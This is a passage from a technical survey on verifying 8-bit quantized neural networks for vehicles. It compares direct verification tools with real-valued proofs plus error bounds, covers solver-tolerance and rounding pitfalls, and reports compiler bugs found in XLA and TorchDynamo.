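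| Radius | MNIST, earlier formulas | MNIST, improved formulas | Fashion-MNIST, improved formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% | 40.9% |

For the MNIST problems that each method solved, the median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. The faster method's average was 90 seconds, so some problems took much longer than most.

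Zhang and colleagues then compared QVIP with the improved bit-vector tool on 6-bit MNIST networks, allowing two hours per image. Both tools used one processor thread.

| Hidden layers | Radius | Bit-vector tool | QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 4 | 54.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 83.7% | 100% |
| 100 | 4 | 0% | 80.8% |
| 64 and 32 | 1 | 42% | 98% |
| 64 and 32 | 4 | 0% | 20.4% |

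On the radius-4 problems that both tools solved for the first network, the bit-vector tool took 4,800 seconds in total and QVIP took 11 seconds. Zhang and colleagues list this network as the one from Henzinger and colleagues, but with only one hidden layer. The original description gives 52,650 parameters, which matches two hidden layers. The bit-vector tool did much worse on the network that Zhang and colleagues trained with two hidden layers, so its earlier results may be for an easier problem than the paper suggests.

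More bits don't necessarily make verification slower. The next table shows how many problems QVIP solved with 28 threads for networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons.

| Bits | Radius 2 | Radius 6 | Radius 20 | Radius 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 26% | 75% | 89.1% |
| 6 | 95.9% | 4% | 29.8% | 74.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At radius 6, QVIP took half a second on average for the 8-bit network. Zhang and colleagues found that problems are hardest when the radius is close to the largest at which the network is still robust. Well inside that limit, rough ranges are often enough for a proof, and well beyond it, counterexamples are easy to find. Their 8-bit and 10-bit networks were more robust, which probably made radius 6 an easy case. Accuracy hardly differed between the networks, so it would not have predicted which were easy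 to verify.

QVIP can also search for that limit directly by repeatedly narrowing the radius. It found the largest robust radius for 68 of 100 images on a 6-bit network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, taking about 17 minutes each. The average radius was 9, compared with 5 for the 4-bit version.

Mistry and colleagues verified larger networks in 8-bit arithmetic. Using eight threads and a limit of one hour per image, they solved all 100 problems for a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, in 162 seconds on average. A bit-vector tool solved none of them. Mistry and colleagues' method also solved all 800 problems on Henzinger and colleagues' networks, in under six seconds on average, while a solver using the improved bit-vector formulas timed out on 288.

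Coarse inputs probably helped. For another 256-neuron network, Mistry and colleagues let each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by up to 0.05 but stored it in steps of 1/32. Each pixel could then take at most five values, compared with about 26 in a full 8-bit image.

The bit-vector tool did better than the integer program on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. It timed out on five of 180 problems, while the integer program timed out on 20 with eight threads and 40 with one. An engineer with a hard problem may therefore benefit from trying both.

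Huang and colleagues tested ordinary 8-bit PyTorch networks, whose arithmetic is closer to that of a vehicle network. The table shows EQV's results for 100 MNIST images, with 30 minutes per image.

| Network | Radius | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 | 4 | 96% | 0% |
| | 8 | 89% | 0% |
| | 16 | 33% | 8% |
| Small convolutional network | 4 | 90% | 0% |
| | 8 | 64% | 1% |
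| | 16 | 11% | 0% |
| Two hidden layers of 512 | 4 | 88% | 11% |
| | 8 | 16% | 82% |
| | 16 | 0% | 78% |

Range propagation made it feasible to verify the largest network. With a five-minute limit at radius 4, the integer program alone ran out of time on 97 of the 100 images. Adding ranges reduced the timeouts to 16, and adding the counterexample search reduced them to 15. Running the integer program and range analysis on 20 threads helped much less, improving efficiency by less than 10%.

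The network with two layers of 512 neurons has about 670,000 weights and biases. That is still small for a vehicle, where an image classifier can need hundreds of times as many operations per pass as this network. Newer methods don't always aim for larger networks. Debbas and colleagues, for example, tested theirs on the small ACAS Xu networks. For now, direct verification suits small networks, or small parts of larger ones, better than complete camera networks.

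### Why integer networks are hard to verify

If the ranges show that a ReLU's input is always positive, a verifier for real-valued networks can treat the ReLU as a linear function, but an 8-bit neuron is still a step function with up to 256 steps even when its output is never clamped.

Solvers for integer programs first drop the whole-number requirement. The rounded value u can then lie anywhere within half a step of v, and each neuron's error can take its worst value independently of the others. If the next neuron has 100 inputs and weights of size 127, these errors can move its accumulator by 6,350, which is 42 output steps at the example neuron's scale. To rule out impossible combinations of errors, the solver has to split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

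Huang and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. EQV left more cases undecided for quantized networks than the corresponding analysis did for the real-valued originals.

Looking for a theoretical explanation, Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. Verifying real-valued ReLU networks against linear conditions is NP-complete: a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder still. The theorem depends on how the requirements and number formats are expressed.

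The proof starts from logical statements of the form "for every A there is a B such that...", which are hard to decide because there are so many cases. With 30 "for every" variables, there are about a billion. The proof builds a network whose outputs are about a billion bits wide, with one bit for each case. The output condition combines these outputs using bitwise "and", "or" and "not", which checks all the cases at once. The problem statement stays short because writing down the width takes only 31 binary digits.

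This relies on the assumptions that the output condition can use logical operations on whole bit strings and that the width, given as a number in the problem statement, can be very large. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their specification language is more powerful than most practical requirements need.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, separate these assumptions.

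| Network in the problem statement | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| To be quantized to a given fixed-point width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| To be converted to a given floating-point format with a fixed exponent size | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| To be converted to any given floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

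If the network is quantized, the problem statement includes its weights at their full bit width. A counterexample is then no longer than the problem statement, and running the network once checks it. The problem is therefore in NP, whichever kind of condition it uses.

The extra difficulty requires both bit-vector conditions and a width that can be very large compared with the problem statement. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specification language and not to quantization, but their own results support only the narrower conclusion, since bit-vector conditions make no difference to a network that is already quantized.

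An 8-bit vehicle network has a fixed bit width, and its requirements are usually linear, such as one score exceeding another. The PSPACE theorem therefore doesn't apply, and verification is NP-complete, as it is for real-valued networks. Unless P equals NP, no tool can verify every such network quickly, and even a good one will sometimes time out.

However, the theorem does not predict how long it will take to verify a particular network. QVIP solved some 8-bit instances of the same NP-complete problem in a fraction of a second and failed on others after two hours. The shared classification also does not mean that integer and real-valued networks are equally easy to verify in practice, because it does not account for differences such as a hundredfold increase in running time. Such an increase can determine whether a proof finishes before a release.

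### Errors in the solver

QVIP, EQV and the tool by Mistry and colleagues all use Gurobi, a general-purpose solver that stores integers as double-precision floating-point numbers. It also accepts solutions that violate the constraints slightly, so a proof about exact integers can depend on inexact calculations.

Mistry and colleagues set Gurobi to treat any value within 10^−9 of a whole number as whole. A binary variable that should be 0 can therefore be 10^−9, and the encoding multiplies it by M. If M is a billion, the product is 1, which lets a neuron output 1 where the clamp should give 0. With M = 255, the product is less than 0.0000003. Calculating M from the neuron's range, instead of choosing an arbitrarily large number, keeps this error small.

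Such deviations usually add outputs that the network can't produce, which causes false alarms. The engineer can detect a false alarm by rounding the reported counterexample to integers and running it through the reference definition.

A false proof is more dangerous. Solvers discard part of the search when the remaining inequalities appear to have no solution, and a floating-point error can make them discard a part that contains a counterexample. Zombori and colleagues showed that this kind of solver can fail this way by producing false proofs with MIPVerify, although they used deliberately extreme weights. An integer network's small weights make large cancellations unlikely, but the solver's internal calculations can still round.

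To check a proof, an engineer can repeat the final query with a solver that has no tolerances, such as a bit-vector solver or one that calculates with exact fractions. Many satisfiability solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to check. If the network is too large for this, the engineer can test the original solver on requirements that known inputs violate by one output step. If the solver finds all of these violations, that is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the solver is right about the real requirement.

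### A badly chosen constant

If the constant ε in the second rounding inequality is too large, it can cause a false proof even when the solver works correctly. For the example neuron, any positive value up to 1/762, or about 0.0013, is correct. Setting ε to 0.03 would allow rounding down only when the difference is at most 0.47. At the input (148, 107), v is 112.474, so rounding down to 112 leaves a difference of 0.474, which is too large. Rounding up to 113 leaves 0.526, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 for rounding up. No value of u satisfies both inequalities, so the search excludes this input.

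It is also the only input in the square with an output of 112. The verifier would therefore report that the score is always at least 113 and wrongly confirm the real-valued network's minimum of 0.264.

Mistry and colleagues' constant can fail in the same way. They note that if it is too small, no value satisfies the inequalities. A verifier reports a property as proved when the inequalities have no solution, so a constant that is too small can make a false property appear true.

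Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by finding the smallest amount by which the two sides of an inequality can differ and choosing a smaller ε. In their example, all the terms are multiples of 1/16, so ε must be less than 1/16. On real chips, ε may have to be far smaller. If the example neuron uses the 32-bit multiplier and a shift of 38, v is a multiple of 2^−38, and a generally safe ε can be no larger than about 4 × 10^−12. That is smaller than Gurobi's tolerance in Mistry and colleagues' tests, so a solver with that tolerance can't reliably enforce it.

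One way around this is to set ε to 0. When v is exactly halfway between two integers, the solver then allows both, which can cause a false alarm but can't exclude the correct output. The other is to compare accumulators instead of rescaled values. The example neuron outputs at least 107 if and only if its accumulator is at least 16231. Neighboring accumulator values differ by 1, which is far larger than any reasonable tolerance.

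The choice of ε is easy to check. For each neuron, a program can use exact arithmetic to confirm, for every possible accumulator value, that the inequalities allow the reference definition's output and no other. The example neuron has 51,766 values to check. Confirming that the whole integer program has a solution isn't enough, because with ε = 0.03 most inputs in the square would still have one.

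### An encoding that differs from the chip

A proof from a correct solver with a safe constant still doesn't apply to the vehicle if the encoding's arithmetic differs from the chip's. Such a mismatch is easy to introduce. Mistry and colleagues' paper gives the correct limits for a signed 8-bit integer in its general formula, but its worked examples clamp 8-bit values to between −256 and 255, a range that requires nine bits. A verifier that used these wider limits would miss every case in which the chip clamps a value at 127.

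The rule for rounding ties can also affect whether a proof holds for the chip. For the tie at the input (0, 0), Huang and colleagues' inequalities give 43, which satisfies a requirement that the score be at least 0.1. A chip that rounds ties to even returns 42, which represents a score below 0.1 and violates the requirement. Setting ε to 0 also avoids this problem, because the inequalities then allow both 42 and 43, and the proof covers either rule. None of the 121 inputs in the square around (0.6, 0.4) produces a tie, so the proof for that square holds under both rules anyway.

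Overflow needs separate handling in an integer program. Mistry and colleagues clamp values that are too large and note that wraparound would be hard to encode. If a chip's accumulator wraps around on overflow, the verifier must either use bit-vectors or first prove that overflow cannot happen. Range propagation already computes bounds for every accumulator, so this proof takes little extra work.

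To test the whole encoding, the engineer can fix all the inputs, remove the output requirement and let the solver calculate the output. The encoding should allow only one output, which should match both the reference definition and the chip. These problems are usually fast to solve because almost nothing is left unknown. As in the earlier tests against the chip, the best inputs are those that distinguish similar conventions.

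## Verifying the real-valued network and adding an error bound

Verifying the integer network directly gets slow at a few hundred thousand weights, and changing a single quantization scale means starting again. An engineer can instead keep the proof about the real-valued network and separately bound how far the integer network's outputs can differ from the real-valued network's. If that bound is small enough compared with the proved margin, the integer network assigns the same class.

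### The transfer rule

Let f_k(x) be the real-valued network's score for class k. Let g_k(x) be the integer network's score for the same input, read back as a real number. Suppose that for every x in the region:

f_c(x) − f_k(x) ≥ m for every rival class k

|g_j(x) − f_j(x)| ≤ E for every class j, including c

The integer network's score for c is then at least f_c(x) − E, and a rival's score is at most f_k(x) + E. Subtracting one from the other gives

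g_c(x) − g_k(x) ≥ f_c(x) − f_k(x) − 2E ≥ m − 2E

If m is greater than 2E, class c has the highest score at every input in the region. If m equals 2E, another class could tie with c, and the tie-breaking rule would determine the output.

With m = 0.30 and E = 0.10, the integer network keeps a margin of at least 0.10. With E = 0.16, the lower bound on the margin is −0.02, so the rule does not prove that the class stays the same. The class would change only if the correct score fell by almost 0.16 and a rival score rose by almost 0.16 at an input where the real-valued margin was close to its minimum, which may never happen.

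The factor of 2 is sometimes larger than necessary. If the two scores have separate error bounds, m only has to exceed the sum of those bounds. Bounding the error of the difference g_c − g_k directly is better still, because both scores contain errors from the same hidden layers and some of these cancel. The factor of 2 doesn't apply to a network that outputs a quantity instead of a class. If the real-valued network's output stays between a and b, the integer network's output stays between a − E and b + E.

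### Rounding the input

The real-valued network takes x as input, while the integer network takes x rounded to its input grid. There are two sound ways to account for this difference.

The first is to include input rounding in E. Rounding changes each input by at most half a step, unless the input is clamped, which can change it by far more. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) gives the example of an 8-bit format with a scale of 0.1 and a zero point of 10. The largest value it can represent is 24.5, so an input of 30 is clamped to 24.5, an error of 5.5.

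The second is to compare the networks only at grid points and extend the real-valued proof to cover every grid point the region can produce. For the earlier region of radius 0.018 around (0.6, 0.4), the first input's grid points run from 0.5804 to 0.6196, slightly beyond the region on both sides, so the margin has to hold over this wider range.

If the requirement concerns raw 8-bit pixels and the network reads those same integers, there is no input rounding to account for.

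### How the error builds up

Write W and b for a layer's original weights and bias, and W′ and b′ for the values that the stored integers represent. If the layer's input differs by d between the two networks, then before the clamp its output differs by

W′d + (W′ − W)x + (b′ − b) + ρ

The first term carries the earlier error forward. The second and third come from rounding the weights and bias, and ρ is the requantization error, which is at most half an output step with rounding to nearest. ReLU never increases the difference between the real-valued and quantized results, but the upper clamp can if the real-valued output exceeds the largest value the integer format can represent.

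Here is the sum for the example neuron over the square of radius 0.02:

| Source of error | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the two inputs | −0.00157 | 0.00157 |
| Storing −0.3 as −0.2992 | 0.00030 | 0.00033 |
| Storing the bias | 0 | 0 |
| Rounding the output | −0.00118 | 0.00118 |
| Total | −0.0024 | 0.0031 |

E is therefore 0.0031, and about half of it comes from the inputs. The margin of 0.014 exceeds 2E, so the class is safe. The lower total also shows that the integer neuron's score is at least 0.264 − 0.0024 = 0.2616, or 111.2 output steps, so the stored integer is at least 112. Direct verification found the same minimum.

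Calculating the two networks' output ranges separately and subtracting them gives a much looser error bound, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. In the square, the real-valued score lies between 0.264 and 0.296, and the integer score between 0.2635 and 0.2965. From these ranges alone, the scores could differ by 0.0325, more than twice the margin.

### QEBVerif

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) turns this layer-by-layer calculation into a tool for networks with quantized weights and activations. One version computes an interval for the difference at each neuron. A symbolic version keeps linear formulas in the inputs, so related errors can cancel in later layers. If neither proves the required bound, the tool encodes both networks in one mixed-integer program and searches for an input where they differ by at least the bound. This second stage makes the method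 complete in principle.

These intervals can be loose. In the paper's small example, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, interval propagation bounds the error between −0.245 and 0.118 over a region of 49 grid points. Running both networks on all 49 points gives errors between −0.152 and 0.002.

The maximum error in this example also depends on how ties are rounded. For a smaller region of nine points, Zhang, Song and Sun give a maximum error of 0.067. At the input (9, 5), a hidden neuron's value before rounding is exactly 2.5. Rounding up gives the published maximum, but rounding to even raises it to 0.071. An error bound, like a direct proof, must therefore use the chip's actual rounding rule.

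The next table shows the symbolic version's results for 8-bit MNIST networks, with every pixel allowed to change by up to three gray levels. The widths are average widths of the predicted class's error interval. Each network had 150 tasks, with required bounds from 1 to 8.

| Hidden layers | Width, separate ranges | Width, symbolic differences | Tasks proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
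| 1 of 100 | 7.95 | 1.02 | 136 | 1.4 s |
| 2 of 100 | 24.58 | 2.14 | 108 | 2.8 s |
| 3 of 100 | 55.42 | 3.48 | 86 | 4.6 s |
| 2 of 512 | 32.43 | 2.39 | 128 | 21 s |
| 4 of 1,024 | 226.1 | 6.20 | 27 | 274 s |

Depth seems to loosen the bounds more than width does, since the network with two layers of 512 has tighter bounds than the one with three layers of 100. The largest network has about four million parameters.

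In a second experiment, which left out the largest network, symbolic propagation alone solved 60.19% of the tasks. Adding the integer program, with a limit of one hour per task, raised this to 85.67%. Adding the hidden neurons' difference intervals as constraints for the solver raised it to 88.59%.

The tool compares the networks at grid points, so its output is valid in the transfer rule only if the real-valued proof covers those points, as in the second method above. For classifiers, the tool bounds only the predicted class's score, so the engineer also has to run the analysis for every rival class. For example, if m is 0.30 and the correct class's score can move by at most 0.10, a rival still wins if its score rises by 0.25 while the correct one falls by 0.10.

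### Zonotopes

Debbas and colleagues track values with zonotopes, the ranges with shared error terms described earlier. To pass one through rounding and clamping in a single step, they enclose the whole staircase in a sloping strip,

λv + μ − e ≤ clamp(round(v)) ≤ λv + μ + e

where v is the value before rounding. This adds only one new error term per neuron, and they prove that the strip is sound and as narrow as any such strip can be.

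In the square, the example neuron never reaches a clamp, so the strip has λ = 1, μ = 0 and e = 0.5. Over the neuron's full input range, v runs from about −84.7 to 255, and the strip has λ = 0.75, μ = 31.6 and e = 32. Nearly all of that error term comes from the bend at zero, with very little from rounding.

A second version, the constrained zonotope, adds constraints such as "the output is at least 0", and the tool solves two linear programs per output. If a linear program takes longer than two seconds, the tool uses the plain zonotope's bound, which is looser but still sound.

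Debbas and colleagues compared both versions with QEBVerif's symbolic propagation on ten ACAS Xu aircraft networks, using 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table gives the average width of the error interval and the average time.

| Radius (input steps) | Width, QEBVerif | Width, constrained | Width, plain | Time, QEBVerif | Time, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.42 s | 0.09 s |
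| 6 | 14.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 0.49 s | 0.17 s |
| 13 | 74 | 112 | 175 | 0.61 s | 0.41 s |
| 19 | 194 | 327 | 512 | 0.64 s | 0.54 s |
| 26 | 435 | 706 | 1,108 | 0.66 s | 0.69 s |

The constrained version's bounds are roughly 70 to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's at the two smallest radii, but looser from radius 13 upward. The plain version takes 1 to 3 milliseconds and is nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif on average, but its bounds are the loosest overall.

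The advantage at small radii comes largely from the 6-bit networks. At radius 6, the widths were 5.1 against QEBVerif's 34.3 for 6 bits, but 5.1 against 7.6 for 8 bits. At 10 bits, QEBVerif's bounds were slightly tighter. All the tests used regions around a single input point, and QEBVerif ran without its integer program.

At radius 19, the zonotope widths changed by less than 0.3% between bit widths. Quantization error should shrink as bits are added, so the bounds at that radius mostly reflect the looseness of the analysis. Some of that looseness probably comes from the bend at zero, which more neurons cross as the region grows. Some may also arise because the method propagates the two networks separately, with unrelated error terms for their inputs. For the example neuron, separate propagation gives an E of about 0.033, which is ten times the earlier figure and too large for the margin.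 On the ACAS Xu networks, however, Debbas and colleagues found that sharing the input terms hardly changed the average width.

Narrower bounds may still be too wide. An interval of width 1.4 means E is at least 0.7, whereas the largest bound Zhang, Song and Sun tried to prove on ACAS Xu networks was 0.4.

### Choosing number formats to meet a bound

One can also start from an acceptable E and look for an efficient number format that achieves it. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) does this for controllers, whose outputs are continuous commands. Safety proofs for controllers usually assume real arithmetic but allow for a bounded disturbance, and that bound gives the acceptable E.

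Their tool, Aster, first uses interval arithmetic to find how many integer bits each operation needs. An integer program then chooses the fractional bits. It minimizes an estimate of the total number of bits, subject to two conditions: no value overflows, even with its error added, and the final error meets the target. The error after layer i is

e_i = A_i · e_(i−1) + 2^(−p_i) + 2^(−r_i)

A_i is the largest sum of absolute weights for any neuron in the layer, and p_i and r_i are the numbers of fractional bits kept after the weighted sum and after adding the bias. Aster assumes the hardware drops remainders, so each operation can lose up to one step.

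The factors in the paper's formula are worth checking before reimplementing it. As printed, the formula adds the input error at the first layer without multiplying it by that layer's weights, which makes the error bound too small when A_1 is greater than 1. The worked example also uses the first layer's sum, 0.35, in place of the second layer's, 0.3. This is harmless because the larger sum only makes the bound looser.

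In one test case, a network with four inputs and a hidden layer of 500 neurons steers a simple model of a car. For an error target of 0.001, Aster chose formats of 18 to 34 bits in under 50 seconds, while Daisy, a general-purpose precision tool, needed more than 2.7 hours. On an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, Aster's version ran in 27 cycles and Daisy's in 178. A guarantee this tight can require wider formats than the hardware supports natively, since even an 18-bit value does not fit the native format of an INT8 accelerator.

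*Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) similarly bounds each neuron's error against the floating-point calculation when generating fixed-point code.

### Catching the remaining cases while driving

When 2E is too large for some inputs, the vehicle can check the integer network's margin during operation. If every score is within E of its real-valued counterpart, an integer margin above 2E guarantees that both networks chose the same class.

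Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute a tighter threshold. For each class, their tool CoMPAQt searches for the largest margin with which the quantized network can predict that class while the original network predicts another. The search covers all possible inputs and allows for half a step of input rounding. To keep it manageable, CoMPAQt replaces the step function in each neuron with a parallelogram. The resulting threshold is sound but may be higher than necessary.

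In operation, the system accepts a result if its margin is above the threshold and otherwise runs a more precise version of the network. On MNIST, ACAS Xu and two tabular datasets, this guaranteed the original network's class for every input and reduced computation by a factor of 3.8 on average. A scheme that uses only low-precision networks needed less computation, agreed with the original network on 99.994% of test inputs, and reported when it could not guarantee the class.

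The first scheme, together with a robustness proof for the original network, gives robustness for the whole system, even where the integer network alone is not robust. This requires a separate bound on the fallback network's rounding error, because CoMPAQt treats the floating-point network as real-valued. The vehicle must also have time to run the fallback within its deadline, even if it rarely needs to.

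### Why average accuracy cannot replace E

Engineers often judge quantization by comparing test accuracy before and after. The difference in accuracy cannot replace E in the transfer rule, because opposite changes cancel. If quantization makes 3% of the answers wrong and corrects another 3%, the difference is zero. Accuracy can even rise. The 8-bit version of Zhang, Song and Sun's largest network classified 98.01% of test images correctly, against 97.97% for the original, although its scores certainly contained errors.

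Averaging the score errors instead of the answers would not help, because a proof must cover the worst input in a region, which may not be in the test set. Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, found that quantization errors in image classifiers were rare and hard to predict but had large effects. They identify inputs near the boundary between two classes as the most sensitive, and a test set may contain few of these.

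Some newer bounds are probabilistic and fall between average-case and worst-case bounds. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) defines a limit that the error stays below with probability at least 1 − δ. This limit helps in choosing bit widths, but the transfer rule needs one that no input in the region exceeds. With δ = 0.001, one input in a thousand may exceed the probabilistic limit.

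### Comparing the two routes

| | Direct verification | Real-valued proof plus E |
|---|---|---|
| Size of network | Up to about 670,000 parameters, with many timeouts | E for about four million parameters, but often too loose |
| Tightness | Exact, if the solver finishes | Loses up to 2E of the margin |
| After requantization | Repeat the whole proof | Recompute E and compare it with m |
| Regression outputs | Proves a range in integer steps | Widens the proved range by E |
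| Near-ties | Can settle them, including the tie rule | Settles nothing when m is at most 2E |
| Verifier's own rounding | Affects one proof | Affects two proofs, with some margin to spare |

The size limit for direct verification comes from Huang and colleagues. The larger figure for the error-bound route needs some caution because it covers only propagation, and the engineer still has to prove the real-valued margin. Computing E exactly is probably harder than direct verification because the solver has to handle two networks, so the error-bound route saves effort only when a rough E is good enough. Neither method has scaled to a complete camera network.

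The strongest argument for the error-bound route is that engineers can reuse its results. If they recalibrate the scales but keep the trained weights, the real-valued proof remains valid. One value of E also applies to every requirement over the same region. Retraining, including training with simulated rounding, changes the weights and invalidates both kinds of proof.

For regression, E bounds the error of a single inference. In a control loop, each output affects later inputs, so small differences can accumulate. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report that an 8-bit ACAS Xu network can lead to flight paths more than 13 miles from the original network's. A proof about the whole loop therefore has to allow for an error of up to E at every step.

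The verifier's own rounding can affect both calculations in the error-bound route. QEBVerif, for example, computes in 32-bit floating point, so its E could come out slightly too small. Requiring m > 2E gives some protection, because it would reject cases like Jia and Rinard's dimmed images, where the margin is almost zero. It would not help against an error as large as the one Zombori and colleagues planted.

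### Choosing and combining the routes

For a small network in its final build, it makes sense to try direct verification first, because a finished proof needs no allowance for error. For a larger network, or one whose scales are still changing, the following order avoids unnecessary work:

1. Quantize the input region and compute a quick E for every output, using the integers in the build.
2. Ask the real-valued verifier to prove a margin greater than 2E. A proof that the class is correct only shows that the margin is above zero.
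3. If the verifier finds an input with a smaller margin, run it through the reference definition. If the integer network chooses the wrong class, the requirement is false and the search is over.
4. Otherwise, tighten E by bounding the difference between two scores, splitting the region, or using an integer program.
5. Use direct verification for the parts of the region that remain.
6. If some parts are still undecided, use a more precise format, retrain for larger margins, or add a check during operation.

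With a radius of 0.035 instead of 0.02, the example neuron's lowest real-valued score is 0.252, a margin of only 0.002 over the rival's 0.25. The integer neuron's score can be up to 0.0025 lower than the real-valued score, so the error bound does not prove the requirement for the whole square.

The error bound proves the requirement wherever the real-valued score is above 0.2525. The remaining inputs all lie in a tiny triangle at one corner and round to the same pair of integers, (144, 111), so direct verification has to check only one case instead of 361. For that pair, the accumulator holds 16329 and the output is 107, the lowest value that meets the requirement.

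## Checking that the compiler preserved the network's function

A proof about the integer network applies to the vehicle only if the compiled program computes the same function. Inference compilers are large and change often, and some of their bugs alter a network's outputs without any warning.

### Errors found in real compilers

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat et al., 2026) describes Google's search for errors in XLA, the compiler that translates networks for its TPU accelerators. The search led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 findings were still under review. In most cases, the program compiled and ran normally but returned wrong numbers. XLA's nearly 200,000 existing test cases, which amount to more than a million runs across different targets, had missed these errors.

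| Part of the compiler | Share of defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level code generation for the main cores | 43% | Wrong mask when storing part of a register |
| Simplification and rewriting of the graph | 25% | Index overflow in nested slices |
| Number formats and emulated arithmetic | 14% | Missing conversion to a narrower format |
| Code for a separate unit, the SparseCore | 10% | Wrong packing of converted integers |
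| Custom kernels | 8% | Duplicated transpose |

Several of these errors are the kind that could affect a quantized network. One rewrite turned "write this value at position 5" into a comparison of 5 with a list of all positions. It stored the list as 8-bit integers, which repeat after 256 values, so in an array of 300 elements the program also overwrote position 261. In another case, the source program converted 1.75 to the integer 1 and then computed running totals. The compiler skipped the conversion, so the compiled program returned 1.75 and 3.5 instead of 1 and 2.

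A third program rounded numbers to FP16 and back to measure the rounding error. XLA kept the values in 32-bit registers and skipped both conversions, so all 131,072 measured errors were 0. The optimized graph still contained the conversions, and the compiler dropped them only when it generated the kernel's code. When engineers split the kernel to inspect it, the program wrote the intermediate value to memory in 16 bits, which restored the rounding and hid the bug. To observe the bug, they had to pause the chip partway through the unmodified kernel and read the chip's registers.

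Google found the errors by generating random programs, by having AI agents read the compiler's code and write tests for it, and by adding a check to its performance tuning. The tuner already ran each kernel in many configurations to find the fastest, so engineers made it also compare the outputs. This check flagged a faulty combination of a convolution and a reduction, and a few days later a customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100 after a compiler update. TensorRT also times alternative kernels, so NVIDIA could run a similar check.

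Errors can also arise before the graph exists. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, studied TorchDynamo, the part of PyTorch that turns a Python program into a graph. Of 123 bugs reported over one year and later fixed, 88 caused crashes, 28 silently changed the program's behavior and 7 caused timeouts. Nearly half (57) arose while TorchDynamo simulated the Python program, often because it mishandled custom classes or containers. In one case it used Python's default definition of equality instead of the programmer's, which gave wrong outputs. Yuan and colleagues then had a language model write tests based on the known causes, and found 23 new bugs by comparing compiled and uncompiled runs. Of these, 15 have been confirmed.

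Neither study gives a rate of silent errors. Users report crashes more readily than slightly wrong numbers, which probably lowers the silent share in the PyTorch data. Google, by contrast, steered its search away from crashes. Neither study covers a vehicle compiler, but XLA fuses layers, splits them into tiles and tunes kernels much as vehicle compilers do, and it has probably had more testing than most of them.

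### What comparing outputs can detect

Testers usually look for such errors by running the same inputs through the compiled program and a trusted version and comparing the results. For integer layers, any difference in the bits is an error. For floating-point layers, testers have to allow a tolerance because harmless reordering also changes the results, but a real error can fall within that tolerance. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an optimization that leaves out a clipping step. If few test inputs reach the clipping limit, the outputs look acceptable.

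A test covers only the array sizes and values it uses. The 8-bit position error can't occur in an array of 100 elements, so tests on small arrays would never reveal it. Testing the release binary avoids this problem because the build fixes the array sizes, but the values still vary with every camera frame.

The trusted version also has to be independent of the version being tested. Google's tool first compares each fused kernel with an unfused version on the same chip, and checks no further if they agree. This saves time but misses any error that both versions share. A software reference that imitates the chip's arithmetic is slower but catches more errors.

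Random inputs can also cause problems. A negative number under a square root produces an invalid result in both the original and compiled networks, and two sums that overflow to infinity appear to match even if one is wrong. Google's tool therefore works backward through the graph to find input ranges that avoid these cases. Cano and colleagues found that even 5% false alarms made compiler engineers ignore the reports.

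### Translation validation

No practical number of tests can rule out a difference on some untested camera image. Translation validation can, for one particular compilation. (Proving a compiler correct once, for every program it might translate, is a different and more demanding approach.) It works as follows:

1. Write the programs before and after the transformation as formulas over the same input variables.
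2. Match their inputs and outputs. The compiler may have transposed or split an array, so the formulas must state which stored element corresponds to which original one.
3. Ask a solver for an input at which two matched outputs differ.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, the transformation is correct for every input, provided the formulas describe the arithmetic correctly. If it finds one, run both programs on that input to confirm the error.

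The compiler might replace 127q₁ in the example neuron with 128q₁ − q₁, because a chip can multiply by 128 with a simple bit shift. The two expressions are always equal, so the solver finds no counterexample. If the compiler instead replaces the division by 152.4 with the 8-bit multiplier described earlier, the solver can return the input (255, 1), where the two outputs differ.

The best-known tool for ordinary software, Alive2, checks transformations in LLVM, a widely used system for generating machine code. It avoids false alarms but can miss bugs because it follows loops only up to a limit (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, *Alive2*, 2021). *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) adds that such tools work at fixed bit widths and that their solvers scale poorly. Fixed widths are no drawback for a finished 8-bit network. The loop limit is more serious,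 because checking ten passes through a loop does not cover a neuron that adds 1,000 products.

### Tensor programs and rewrite rules

Tools designed for neural networks avoid unrolling by representing a whole array operation as one formula. One SMT-based validator does this for MLIR, an open compiler framework used by TensorFlow Lite and others. The validator covers the stage where the compiler turns tensor operations into loops and assigns memory.

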